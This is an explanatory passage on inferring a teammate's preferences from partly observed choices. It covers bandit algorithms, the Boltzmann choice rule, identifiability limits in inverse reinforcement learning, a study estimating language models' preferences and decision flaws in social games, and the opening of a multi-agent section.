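# Inferring preferences from teammates' choices when choices and outcomes are only partly seen

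## What does an observer see, and how does a choice become evidence about a reward?

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all study it. For example, a colleague who passes the free coffee machine and walks three blocks to a café probably cares about good coffee. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* uses this example to introduce the principle that agents act only when the result is worth what it takes to get it. The inference is often harder in a team, because members don't see what the others get from their actions and may not see all of those actions.

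In the simplest version, an observer watches a teammate choose repeatedly between options A and B, and wants to know which is better for the teammate and by how much. The teammate may be a person, a robot or a program, and the options may be routes, tools or medical treatments. Many papers call the teammate the "expert" or "demonstrator" and the options "actions" or "arms".

### Reward, outcome, belief and choice

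An option's reward is its average payoff to the agent that chooses it, and an outcome is the payoff from a single choice. If option A yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its reward is 0.6, although every outcome is either 1 or 0. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, also distinguishes an option's payoff distribution from its mean, but like most of that literature, he uses "reward" for single payoffs too.

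A belief is the teammate's own estimate of how much reward each option gives, and it can be wrong. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, separate belief-like states about what is probable from desire-like states about what is valuable. A rat pulls a lever because it expects food and because it is hungry. The pull alone does not distinguish a starving rat that thinks food is unlikely from a slightly hungry one that is sure food will come. In the same way, a teammate who picks B may really get more from B or may only think so, and the observer sees only the choice.

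The reward being inferred is the teammate's, which may differ from the observer's. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) allows for other agents whose behaviour is irrelevant to the observer, or even misleading. *Lean From Thy Neighbor* (2017), a study of learning in networks, assumes some similarity between neighbours' rewards. Without it, an individual could not improve her own choices by watching her neighbours, though she could still learn what they like.

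### Levels of observation

Suppose the teammate chooses A, A, B, A over four rounds and receives 1, 0, 1, 1. Depending on the level of observation, the observer's record of those rounds could look like any of these:

| Level of observation | The observer's record |
|---|---|
| Choices only | A, A, B, A |
| Choices with some outcomes | A (1), A, B, A (1) |
| Choices with all outcomes | A (1), A (0), B (1), A (1) |
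| Explicit statement | "I prefer A", with or without the choices |

In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, a single "social agent" sees which option every other agent picks in each round, but not their payoffs. Economists have studied a similar restriction since the early 1990s. In their models of sequential social learning, as *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) describes them, each agent has a private signal about the options, and later agents see only what earlier ones chose. In *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, each individual sees both her neighbours' actions and what those actions earned, so she sees payoffs only for options that somebody chose. Slivkins reserves the term "full feedback" for cases where the agent sees the payoff of every option, such as an investor who buys one stock and can look up how all the others did.

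The level of observation can change the conclusion. In the four rounds above, A paid off in two tries out of three and B in its only try, so the payoffs slightly favor B while the choices favor A, though neither is strong evidence after only four rounds. An observer who sees payoffs can average them, but one who sees only choices needs a theory of how the teammate gets from rewards to choices.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that explicit statements can be read as evidence in the same way as other behaviour. They treat spoken instructions, answers to comparison questions and full demonstrations of a task as choices from a set of options. They even include switching off a robot, since the person could have left it running. The same mathematics then applies to all of these, but the observer doesn't always know the set of options. Someone who answers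 a comparison question picks from two behaviours on display, while someone who demonstrates a task picks from everything they might have done instead, which the observer has to guess. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. For example, choosing A is not evidence of preferring A to B if B was out of stock.

### Missed choices, misread choices and missed outcomes

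Observation can fail in several ways, and it matters whether the observer knows that it has failed. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the inference problem first for behaviour that the observer sees perfectly, and then for cases where the observer misses or misreads some of the demonstrator's actions. They treat separately the case of a demonstrator whose own senses are poor. The observer's record may then be flawless, but the behaviour may still look odd because the demonstrator did not know what situation it was in.

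Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, describe a case with both faults, in which a robot learns to sort onions on a conveyor by watching a human worker. Other workers sometimes block the camera, and the camera cannot always tell a blemished onion from a sound one. The method assumes that the robot knows which stretches the camera missed, which seems fair, since a blocked view is easy to notice. The robot cannot tell whether a single reading is wrong, so the method also assumes that the robot knows its error rates, meaning the probability of each reading given what the worker really did. That is a stronger assumption, because somebody has to measure those rates.

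An observer can also miss a choice without knowing it. Communication engineers model this kind of loss with a deletion-substitution channel. In the version in *Bounds on the Capacity of Random Insertion and Deletion-Additive Noise Channels* (2011), the channel drops each bit of a message with one probability and flips bits with another, and neither sender nor receiver knows where. An erasure channel, by contrast, marks each missing bit and is much simpler to analyse. If a teammate chooses A, A, B, A and the observer misses B, the record is A, A, ?, A with a marked gap and A, A, A without one. The unmarked record looks complete but puts the last choice in the wrong round, which is a problem if the observer wants to match choices to payoffs or track how the teammate changes over time. If the observer instead misreads B as A, the record is A, A, A, A, and the error is even harder to notice because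 the length is right.

A missed outcome is a payoff that occurred but that an agent did not register. The agent usually knows about the gap, but often not the reason for it. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, sort the reasons into three classes:

- The loss has nothing to do with the option, the payoff or anything else, as with a power cut. The agent can then ignore the gaps.
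- The loss depends on the option and on some side information that the agent does see, such as how long a visitor stayed on a web page. The agent can correct for it by averaging the recorded payoffs separately for each value of the side information and then weighting those averages by how often each value occurs.
- The loss depends on the payoff itself. In a clinical trial, the patients with the worst side effects are the likeliest to drop out.

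The last class is the most harmful. If A pays 1 half the time, and the agent registers every 1 but only half of the 0s, the recorded payoffs average 0.67 although the reward is 0.5. This can happen to the observer, who then misjudges the options, or to the teammate, who then learns the wrong values from its own payoffs and chooses differently. In the second case, even a perfect record of the teammate's choices reflects the error.

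### Bandit problems and how a teammate might learn

The standard model of how the teammate forms beliefs about A and B is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. An agent chooses one of K options in each of T rounds. Each option has a fixed payoff distribution that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees a payoff only from the option it chooses. It therefore has to spend some rounds learning about the options (exploration) and others using what it has learned (exploitation).

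The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. In Slivkins's notation,

R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ\* is the reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the reward of the option chosen in round t. If A's reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, every choice of B adds 0.2, and thirty choices of B in a hundred rounds cost 6. Luck does not enter into it. A choice of B that happens to pay 1 still adds 0.2.

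Always choosing the option that has looked best so far can fail badly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three options that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an initial estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose the agent tries the worst option twice and succeeds both times. Its estimate for that option rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so it keeps choosing the same option. Over time the estimate settles near the true 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent may never try the others, and an observer would see a teammate repeatedly choosing its worst option.

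Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods avoid this by adding a margin for uncertainty to each option's average payoff so far. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the option more often, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Slivkins gives the margin as √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of tries. With T = 1,000, if A averages 0.6 over 100 tries and B averages 0.4 over 10, A's total is 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97 and B's is 0.4 + 1.18 = 1.58, so the agent picks B. If B's average stays at 0.4, the agent will pick it 33 times in a row before returning to A. The method works because, as long as the true rewards lie within the margins, the option the agent picks can fall short of the best by at most twice its own margin, so an option with many tries cannot be much worse than the best. Regret then grows no faster than about √(KT log T), compared with T^(2/3) for an agent that tests every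 option a fixed number of times and then commits to one. When the gap between the options is fixed, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and grew out of the design of clinical trials, explores by chance. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's reward. In every round it draws one random value from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the payoff. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the agent only has to count each option's successes S and failures F and draw from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts rise. Russo and colleagues give an example with 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one option, 400 in 1,000 of another, and 2 in 5 of a third. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18,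 which are also the probabilities that each is the best. It therefore almost never picks the second option, which is almost certainly inferior, but keeps testing the third, which has been tried only five times. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(KT ln T), and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses both methods as baselines, describes their regret as nearly the best possible.

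These guarantees assume that the agent registers its payoffs. When payoffs go missing at random, Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the bound gets worse only by a factor of 1/√γ, where γ is the share of payoffs the agent registers, so the bound doubles if the agent registers one in four. But when the gaps depend on side information, any method that ignores this information, including standard UCB, can have regret proportional to T, which means the agent keeps losing at the same rate.

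### Markov decision processes and inverse reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, only knowledge carries over from one round to the next. In many other tasks more carries over, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for picking actions in each state. The value of an action, written Q, includes both its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. The choice between A and B is the special case with a single state. If choosing A today made B more rewarding tomorrow, the teammate's choice of A would also reflect B's reward, and the observer would have to separate the two.

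Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour, given everything else about the decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from rewards and looking for good behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which copies the actions themselves, for instance by learning to turn right at a particular intersection. Much of the appeal of inferring a reward, such as one for a short and safe trip, is that it still applies after the road changes, when a copied turn is of little use. However, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, including one that gives zero to everything.

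### The Boltzmann choice rule

To get from choices back to rewards, an observer needs a choice rule, an assumed link from rewards to the probability of each choice. The rule "the teammate always picks the better option" is too brittle, because a record of A, A, B, A would contradict it whichever option was better. The most common alternative is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βR(a)). With two options this gives

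P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

The number β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the teammate flips a coin. If A is better by 1, the teammate picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and as β grows without limit it picks A every time. Only the product of β and the difference in reward matters, so a difference of 0.2 with β = 5 produces the same behaviour as a difference of 1 with β = 1. (Some papers divide by β instead of multiplying, as in one formula that Arora and Doshi reproduce, and there a larger number means a more erratic teammate.)

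*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the Boltzmann rule to work by Luce in 1959. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for an agent that settles for a reward close enough to the best. Among all patterns of choice that reach that standard on average, the Boltzmann rule assumes the least about anything else. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, by Ortega and Braun, in which the agent starts out indifferent and has a limited amount of energy, represented by β, for finding out which option is good. Both derivations make the rule a reasonable default, but neither shows that a given teammate follows it.

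For tasks with many states, researchers put the long-run value Q in place of R, as Suresh and Doshi do for the onion sorter.

### A worked Bayesian update

Suppose the observer considers just two hypotheses. Under "A-better", A's reward exceeds B's by 1. Under "B-better", B's exceeds A's by 1. The observer gives each a probability of one half to begin with and takes β to be 1. The choice rule then gives the probability of seeing the teammate pick A:

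- 0.73 if A-better is true
- 0.27 if B-better is true

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescales so that the results add up to 1. After one choice of A, the probability of A-better is

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

Longer records are easier to handle with odds. The ratio of 0.73 to 0.27 is e, about 2.72, so every choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A-better by 2.72 and every choice of B divides them by the same amount. For the record A, A, B, A the odds are e³ / e = e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. Only the difference between the number of A and B choices matters, not their order or total. A record of 52 choices of A and 50 of B therefore also gives 0.88, even though it suggests that the teammate hardly cares. The observer cannot reach that conclusion because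 "no difference" was not among the hypotheses it considered. The 102 choices are about 77,000 times more probable under "no difference" than under A-better. Practical methods therefore spread the prior over a range of possible rewards.

People seem to reason in a similar way. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that observers can revise their view of what someone wants after a single action. According to research reviewed in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and preschoolers infer a preference when someone's picks differ from what random sampling would produce. *The Child as Econometrician* compared children's judgments with a Bayesian model of this general kind, borrowed from econometrics, and found that the judgments were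 consistent with the model across a range of experiments.

### What the update took for granted

The figure of 0.88 depends on the observer knowing the choice rule. With the same four choices, the probability of A-better is 0.55 if β = 0.1 and 0.998 if β = 3, so the observer's confidence depends as much on the assumed precision as on the teammate's choices. The form of the rule matters too. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice at β = 10. Using the wrong model affected inference far more than the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a modest reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

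The update above also assumes that the teammate knows the rewards. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* explicitly assumes that the agents know the reward function and the modeller does not. The assumption fails when the teammate is still learning. The UCB agent picked B 33 times in a row because it knew little about B, but the update would have counted each pick as evidence that B is better.

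Finally, the observer has to record every choice correctly. If the observer had missed the one choice of B, the record would have been A, A, A, and the probability of A-better would have been 0.95. If the observer had misread that choice as A, the probability would have been 0.98. Either mistake makes the observer more confident, and if choices of B are harder to detect than choices of A, a longer record does not correct the error.

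## Can rewards be identified from choices alone?

Suppose the observer has an unlimited record of one teammate's choices, with none missed or misread, and the teammate has finished learning and acts alone. Even then, the choices between A and B settle only part of the question. Under the Boltzmann rule, the share of A choices gives the observer

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β(R(A) − R(B)).

If the teammate picks A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds of picking A are about 1. The observer can't recover the zero point of the rewards, because rewards of 101 and 100 lead to the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. The observer can't recover the scale either without knowing β, since the choices depend only on β times the difference in rewards.

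Adding a third option, C, lets the observer learn a little more. The observer can then compare reward gaps, because β cancels out of their ratio, and may learn, for example, that A beats B by twice as much as B beats C. This works only because the teammate sometimes picks the worse option. If the teammate always picked the better one, its choices would reveal only the order of the three options.

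Not knowing the zero point and scale of someone's rewards does little harm. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to not knowing whether someone counts in dollars or cents. Sequential decisions create a more serious ambiguity.

### Many rewards fit the same sequential behaviour

In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh give, where the reward R depends only on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

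(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of every state, so the condition requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would reach. If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for every policy and the condition always holds, so any behavior is consistent with a teammate that cares about nothing. Watching the teammate in more environments doesn't help, because the zero reward fits those too. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that favors rewards making the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

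The Boltzmann rule gets rid of the zero reward, since a teammate with nothing to gain would choose at random. But it leaves plenty of others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a teammate that maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices unpredictable. Such a teammate follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, applied to long-run values:

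log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − v(s)) / λ,

where v(s) is the value of being in state s. Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s', the observer can solve for the reward:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s).

The observer knows π from the record and can learn the transition probabilities from it, but the record gives no direct information about v. Cao and colleagues prove that putting any function v into this formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns.

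For a two-state example, let A be a light job and B a heavy one. After A the teammate is fresh in the next round, and after B it is tired. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose the teammate picks A 73% of the time in both states. These two rewards both fit:

| Candidate reward | A when fresh | B when fresh | A when tired | B when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A-better" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "B-tiring" | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

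Under A-better, the teammate likes the light job more. Under B-tiring, it likes the heavy job more by 1, but being tired lowers its reward by 4 in the next round. Discounted by half, that loss is 2, so A comes out ahead by 1 overall. Setting v to 2.63 in both states gives the A-better reward, and setting it to 8.63 when fresh and 4.63 when tired gives B-tiring. For example, the B-tiring reward for choosing B when fresh is log 0.27 − 0.5 × 4.63 + 8.63 = 5.

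Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect assume a constant v, and so treat the teammate as short-sighted. Here such a method would return A-better, which predicts the teammate's choices well in the same job. But if the teammate gets a break after every round and always starts fresh, A-better still predicts 73% A, while B-tiring predicts 73% B.

### What each kind of data leaves open

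Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this kind of comparison into a general test. They group rewards that would produce the same data, and describe each group by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. If all the rewards in a group give the same answer for a given purpose, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose.

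Potential shaping is the most important of these. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Along any path the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so they don't favor one path over another. Choosing Φ is the same freedom as choosing v. In the example, potentials of −6 for fresh and −2 for tired turn A-better into B-tiring. With a single state, potential shaping can only add a constant, which is the lost zero point again.

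A further change, called S'-redistribution, applies when the reward also depends on the next state. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average reward for each action the same. If a job is equally likely to leave the teammate fresh or tired, a reward of 2 for ending fresh and 0 for ending tired gives the teammate the same average reward as 1 for either result.

Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons, where a person sees two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and picks the better one. The results in the table apply when data is unlimited, the environment is known and, where there is noise, β is known.

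| What the observer has | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Boltzmann behaviour in every state | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and any change to transitions that cannot be reached |
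| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least positive rescaling and changes to impossible transitions, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. If people make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, the rate of mistakes measures the difference in their values, just as a teammate's occasional choices of B revealed the size of the gap between A and B. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form. Measuring the difference also requires repeating every comparison enough times to estimate the probability of each choice.

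Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Nearly all of these sources are sufficient for finding a best policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which may not be sufficient when actions have uncertain results. For example, an observer who knows only that a teammate prefers A to B and B to C can't tell whether the teammate would prefer a certain B to an even chance of A or C. Ranking all policies requires more information. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that Boltzmann behaviour is sufficient for this, but that optimal behaviour generally is not, except with one state and two actions.

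Ambiguity in the inferred reward becomes a problem when the reward is used in a different environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They show that if the transition probabilities change, even in one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect the next state.

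A tiny change in probabilities can have a large effect because the theorem allows rewards of any size. Suppose a job leaves the teammate fresh or tired with probability 0.5 each. A reward of +1,000 for ending up fresh and −1,000 for ending up tired averages zero, so choices between jobs would not reveal it. If the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the average becomes 20. If an observer could rule out rewards beyond ±10, the same shift would cause an error of at most 0.2. The theorem describes what choices guarantee without further assumptions, and in practice a sensible limit on rewards may remove much of the danger from small changes.

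### What restores identification

Observing choices under different conditions, while the reward stays the same, can separate immediate payoffs from future ones. In the example, breaks between rounds would distinguish the two hypotheses. If the teammate switches to B once it no longer has to work tired, B-tiring is right and A-better is wrong. A different discount factor would also distinguish them. A's advantage over B is always 1 under A-better, but under B-tiring it is 4γ − 1, which is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 0 at γ = 0.25.

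Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Take two decision problems with the same states, actions and reward, but with different discount factors γ and γ̃ or different transition probabilities. The observer looks for functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

for every state and action, where Ẽ is the average under the second problem's transition probabilities. If this forces at least one of the two functions to be constant, the pair of problems is "value-distinguishing", and the two policies together fix the reward up to an added constant. The equations number one per state and action, against two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds if actions have varied enough effects on what happens next. It fails if the teammate gets tired or recovers at the same rate whatever it does, because then its choices never reveal how much it minds being tired.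 When the condition only just holds, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know λ, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities, and must be right that the reward stayed the same.

A deadline can serve the same purpose. If the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what, if anything, the teammate receives at the end, then choices in the last round show the immediate rewards, because no unknown future rewards affect them. Suppose the teammate works many two-round shifts, always starting fresh, and gets nothing extra at the end. In the last round it has no reason to avoid being tired afterwards, so under B-tiring it should mostly pick B. Its choices in the first round then show how much it values starting the second round fresh. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if there is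 some time at which the teammate could be in any state and its possible sequences of actions divide its time among the states in enough different ways; in this example, two rounds suffice.

The observer can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the job. Then the only explanation for 73% A is that a fresh round gives 2 more reward than a tired one. Cao and colleagues show that, in deterministic environments, this assumption identifies the reward if and only if all the states are linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the teammate can reach either one in a single step from the same state. But the assumption also rules out both A-better and B-tiring from the start, and the observer can't tell from the 73% whether that is right.

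Amin and Singh go further and let the observer design the environments. Their agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. The procedure has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. The choice shows which state is better. As in a knockout tournament, about log₂ d experiments find the best of d states, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
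2. For each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By changing α and halving the range each time, the observer finds the point at which the agent is indifferent. If that point is α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

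The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for an accuracy of ε. The zero point and scale of the rewards remain unknown, and the case of an agent that really is indifferent to everything remains unresolved.

Real observers rarely have that much power. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh let the observer build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. From a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5. The observer could instead choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could. Amin and Singh prove that this strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible one. Someone observing a teammate usually has to wait for circumstances to change on their own.

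### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

These results all assume that the observer knows how the teammate chooses. Skalse and Abate study how wrong that assumption can be before the inference fails. A wrong β in the Boltzmann rule only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, much larger errors are tolerable. The Boltzmann rule then gives the right answer for any teammate that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, regardless of the exact probabilities. Assuming perfectly optimal choice provides no such tolerance.

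Mistakes about the discount factor or the environment are more dangerous. Suppose B-tiring is true and the observer knows that being tired lowers the teammate's reward by 4 a round. If the teammate chooses A 73% of the time, A's immediate advantage is 1 − 4γ, which is −1 at the true γ of 0.5. An observer that believes γ is 0.2 gets +0.2 and wrongly concludes that the teammate prefers the light job. Skalse and Abate prove that no model with the usual ambiguities is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, apart from a trivial exception for the discount factor when actions don't affect the next state.

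People may not have a fixed discount factor. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away gets weight γᵗ, so preferences between two future plans stay the same as time passes. There is much evidence that people discount hyperbolically instead, with weight 1/(1 + kt), which can make them change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym, where buying a membership has reward −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

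What the person does depends on how they deal with the conflict. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees that they would go home and never buys it. An observer who assumed optimal choice with exponential discounting could explain the naïve person's behavior only by concluding that buying the membership is free or enjoyable in itself.

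The reward can remain ambiguous even when the person's discounting is known. Skalse and Abate show that, in nearly every environment where the task ends within a fixed number of steps, for any reward there is another that leads this person to behave identically but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person's weight on the next step equals the exponential discount factor γ. A robot that discounts exponentially could therefore fit a hyperbolic teammate's behaviour perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal on the teammate's behalf.

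### Can behaviour separate preferences from flaws?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both the choice rule and the reward, even with a preference for simple explanations. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate summarise these results as showing that a method that infers both together and favours the simplest pair overall will always face degenerate solutions.

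Suppose a teammate picks A over B 73% of the time. It may like A more and choose fairly well, with a reward difference (A minus B) of 1 and β = 1. It may like B more but tend to choose the worse option, with a difference of −1 and β = −1. Or it may like neither and have a habit of picking A 73% of the time. All three explanations fit equally well, however many of these choices we observe. Favoring the simplest explanation does not identify the reward, because reversing the signs of both the reward and β barely lengthens the description, and the habit is simpler than either alternative. Observing more environments does not separate the first two explanations, because the minus signs cancel in every environment.

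A natural reply is that nobody starts from behaviour alone. Most observers would assume that β is positive, which rules out the perverse teammate. Skalse and Abate's result on tolerance suggests that another modest assumption can help, though they do not present it as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. If the teammate picks the best action more often than any other in every state, the observer can find its best policy without knowing anything more about its flaws. That condition may not hold in every state, because a short-sighted person or the naïve gym member may choose wrongly most of the time in certain situations. The observer then needs to know which situations those are, and has to learn this from something other than the same choices, such as psychology or earlier tasks where the person's goal was obvious. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the choice rule and the reward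 in separate steps, and concluded that this has significant practical difficulties of its own.

The impossibility result seems right but limited. It rules out a purely automatic way to separate preferences from flaws, but it doesn't show how well an observer can do with reasonable assumptions.

### A joint estimate for language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) estimates preferences and decision flaws together for three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner. In a public goods game, contributions cost the giver but raise total earnings. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them. In the third game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

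The preference part of their model values an outcome as

U = (1/10) × {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θₙE},

where X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weight θₘ is for money, θₐ is the share of that weight given to the partner, θₑ is for avoiding inequality and θₙ is for the environment. The decision part has five numbers: the choice precision β, a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the rate of purely random choices. Abels and colleagues require θₘ, θₙ and the absolute value of θₑ to add up to 1, because the choices could not otherwise separate the size of the weights from β. This is the lost scale from the choice between A and B.

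To check the estimates, they instructed each language model to adopt one of 24 profiles, such as caring only about its own money or only about the environment. Of these profiles, 23 had usable numerical targets. For each game they created 500 scenarios with different stakes, partners and lengths, from one to five rounds, and repeated 100 of them ten times. Varying the scenarios partly serves the same purpose as observing a teammate in several environments. Each language model knew the partner's rule, so the estimates did not have to account for mistaken beliefs about the partner.

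The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the shared-resource game. They were good at the extremes and poor in between. When the instructions gave the partner's earnings a share of 0 or 1, the estimates averaged 0.05 and 0.93. But intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 were estimated at 0.47 and 0.48, nearly the same. For the instruction to care only about the environment (a target of 1), the estimates averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

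These gaps could mean that the language models did not fully adopt the profiles, or that the method estimated their preferences incorrectly. Tests of prediction help somewhat to distinguish these explanations. The joint model predicted new choices better, on all six measures in every game, than a version that kept the intended preferences and estimated only the flaws, so the departures from the instructions are systematic. It also did better than a version that estimated preferences while assuming nearly perfect decisions. When applied to a different game without refitting, the joint model's estimates usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended preferences.

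However, a model can predict choices well without identifying the rewards behind them. If a low contribution could come from selfishness, short planning or heavy discounting, several combinations of these may predict equally well. Abels and colleagues say that estimating preferences and decision-making flaws jointly does not establish a unique separation between them. Their prior assumptions favour nearly optimal decisions, so when preferences and flaws explain the choices equally well, the method tends to attribute the choices to preferences.

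## Does watching several interacting agents settle what one leaves open?

Watching a whole team gives the observer more choices to learn from, but each choice is harder to interpret because an agent's best choice depends on what the others do. A driver who gives way at a junction may be patient, or may have noticed that the other car isn't going to stop. The observer therefore has to judge each teammate's choice against the others' behaviour.

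The observer usually assumes that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The observer then looks for rewards that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium.

### One equilibrium rules out very little

Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of all such rewards the feasible reward set. Let π be the observed equilibrium, with πᵢ the policy of agent i and π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone else. A set of rewards, one for each agent, is feasible if

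Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π'ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π'ᵢ, where Vᵢ is the agent's long-run value. A reward of zero for everyone always passes, as it did for a single agent. Interaction adds another gap, because the condition tests each agent only against what the others actually did.

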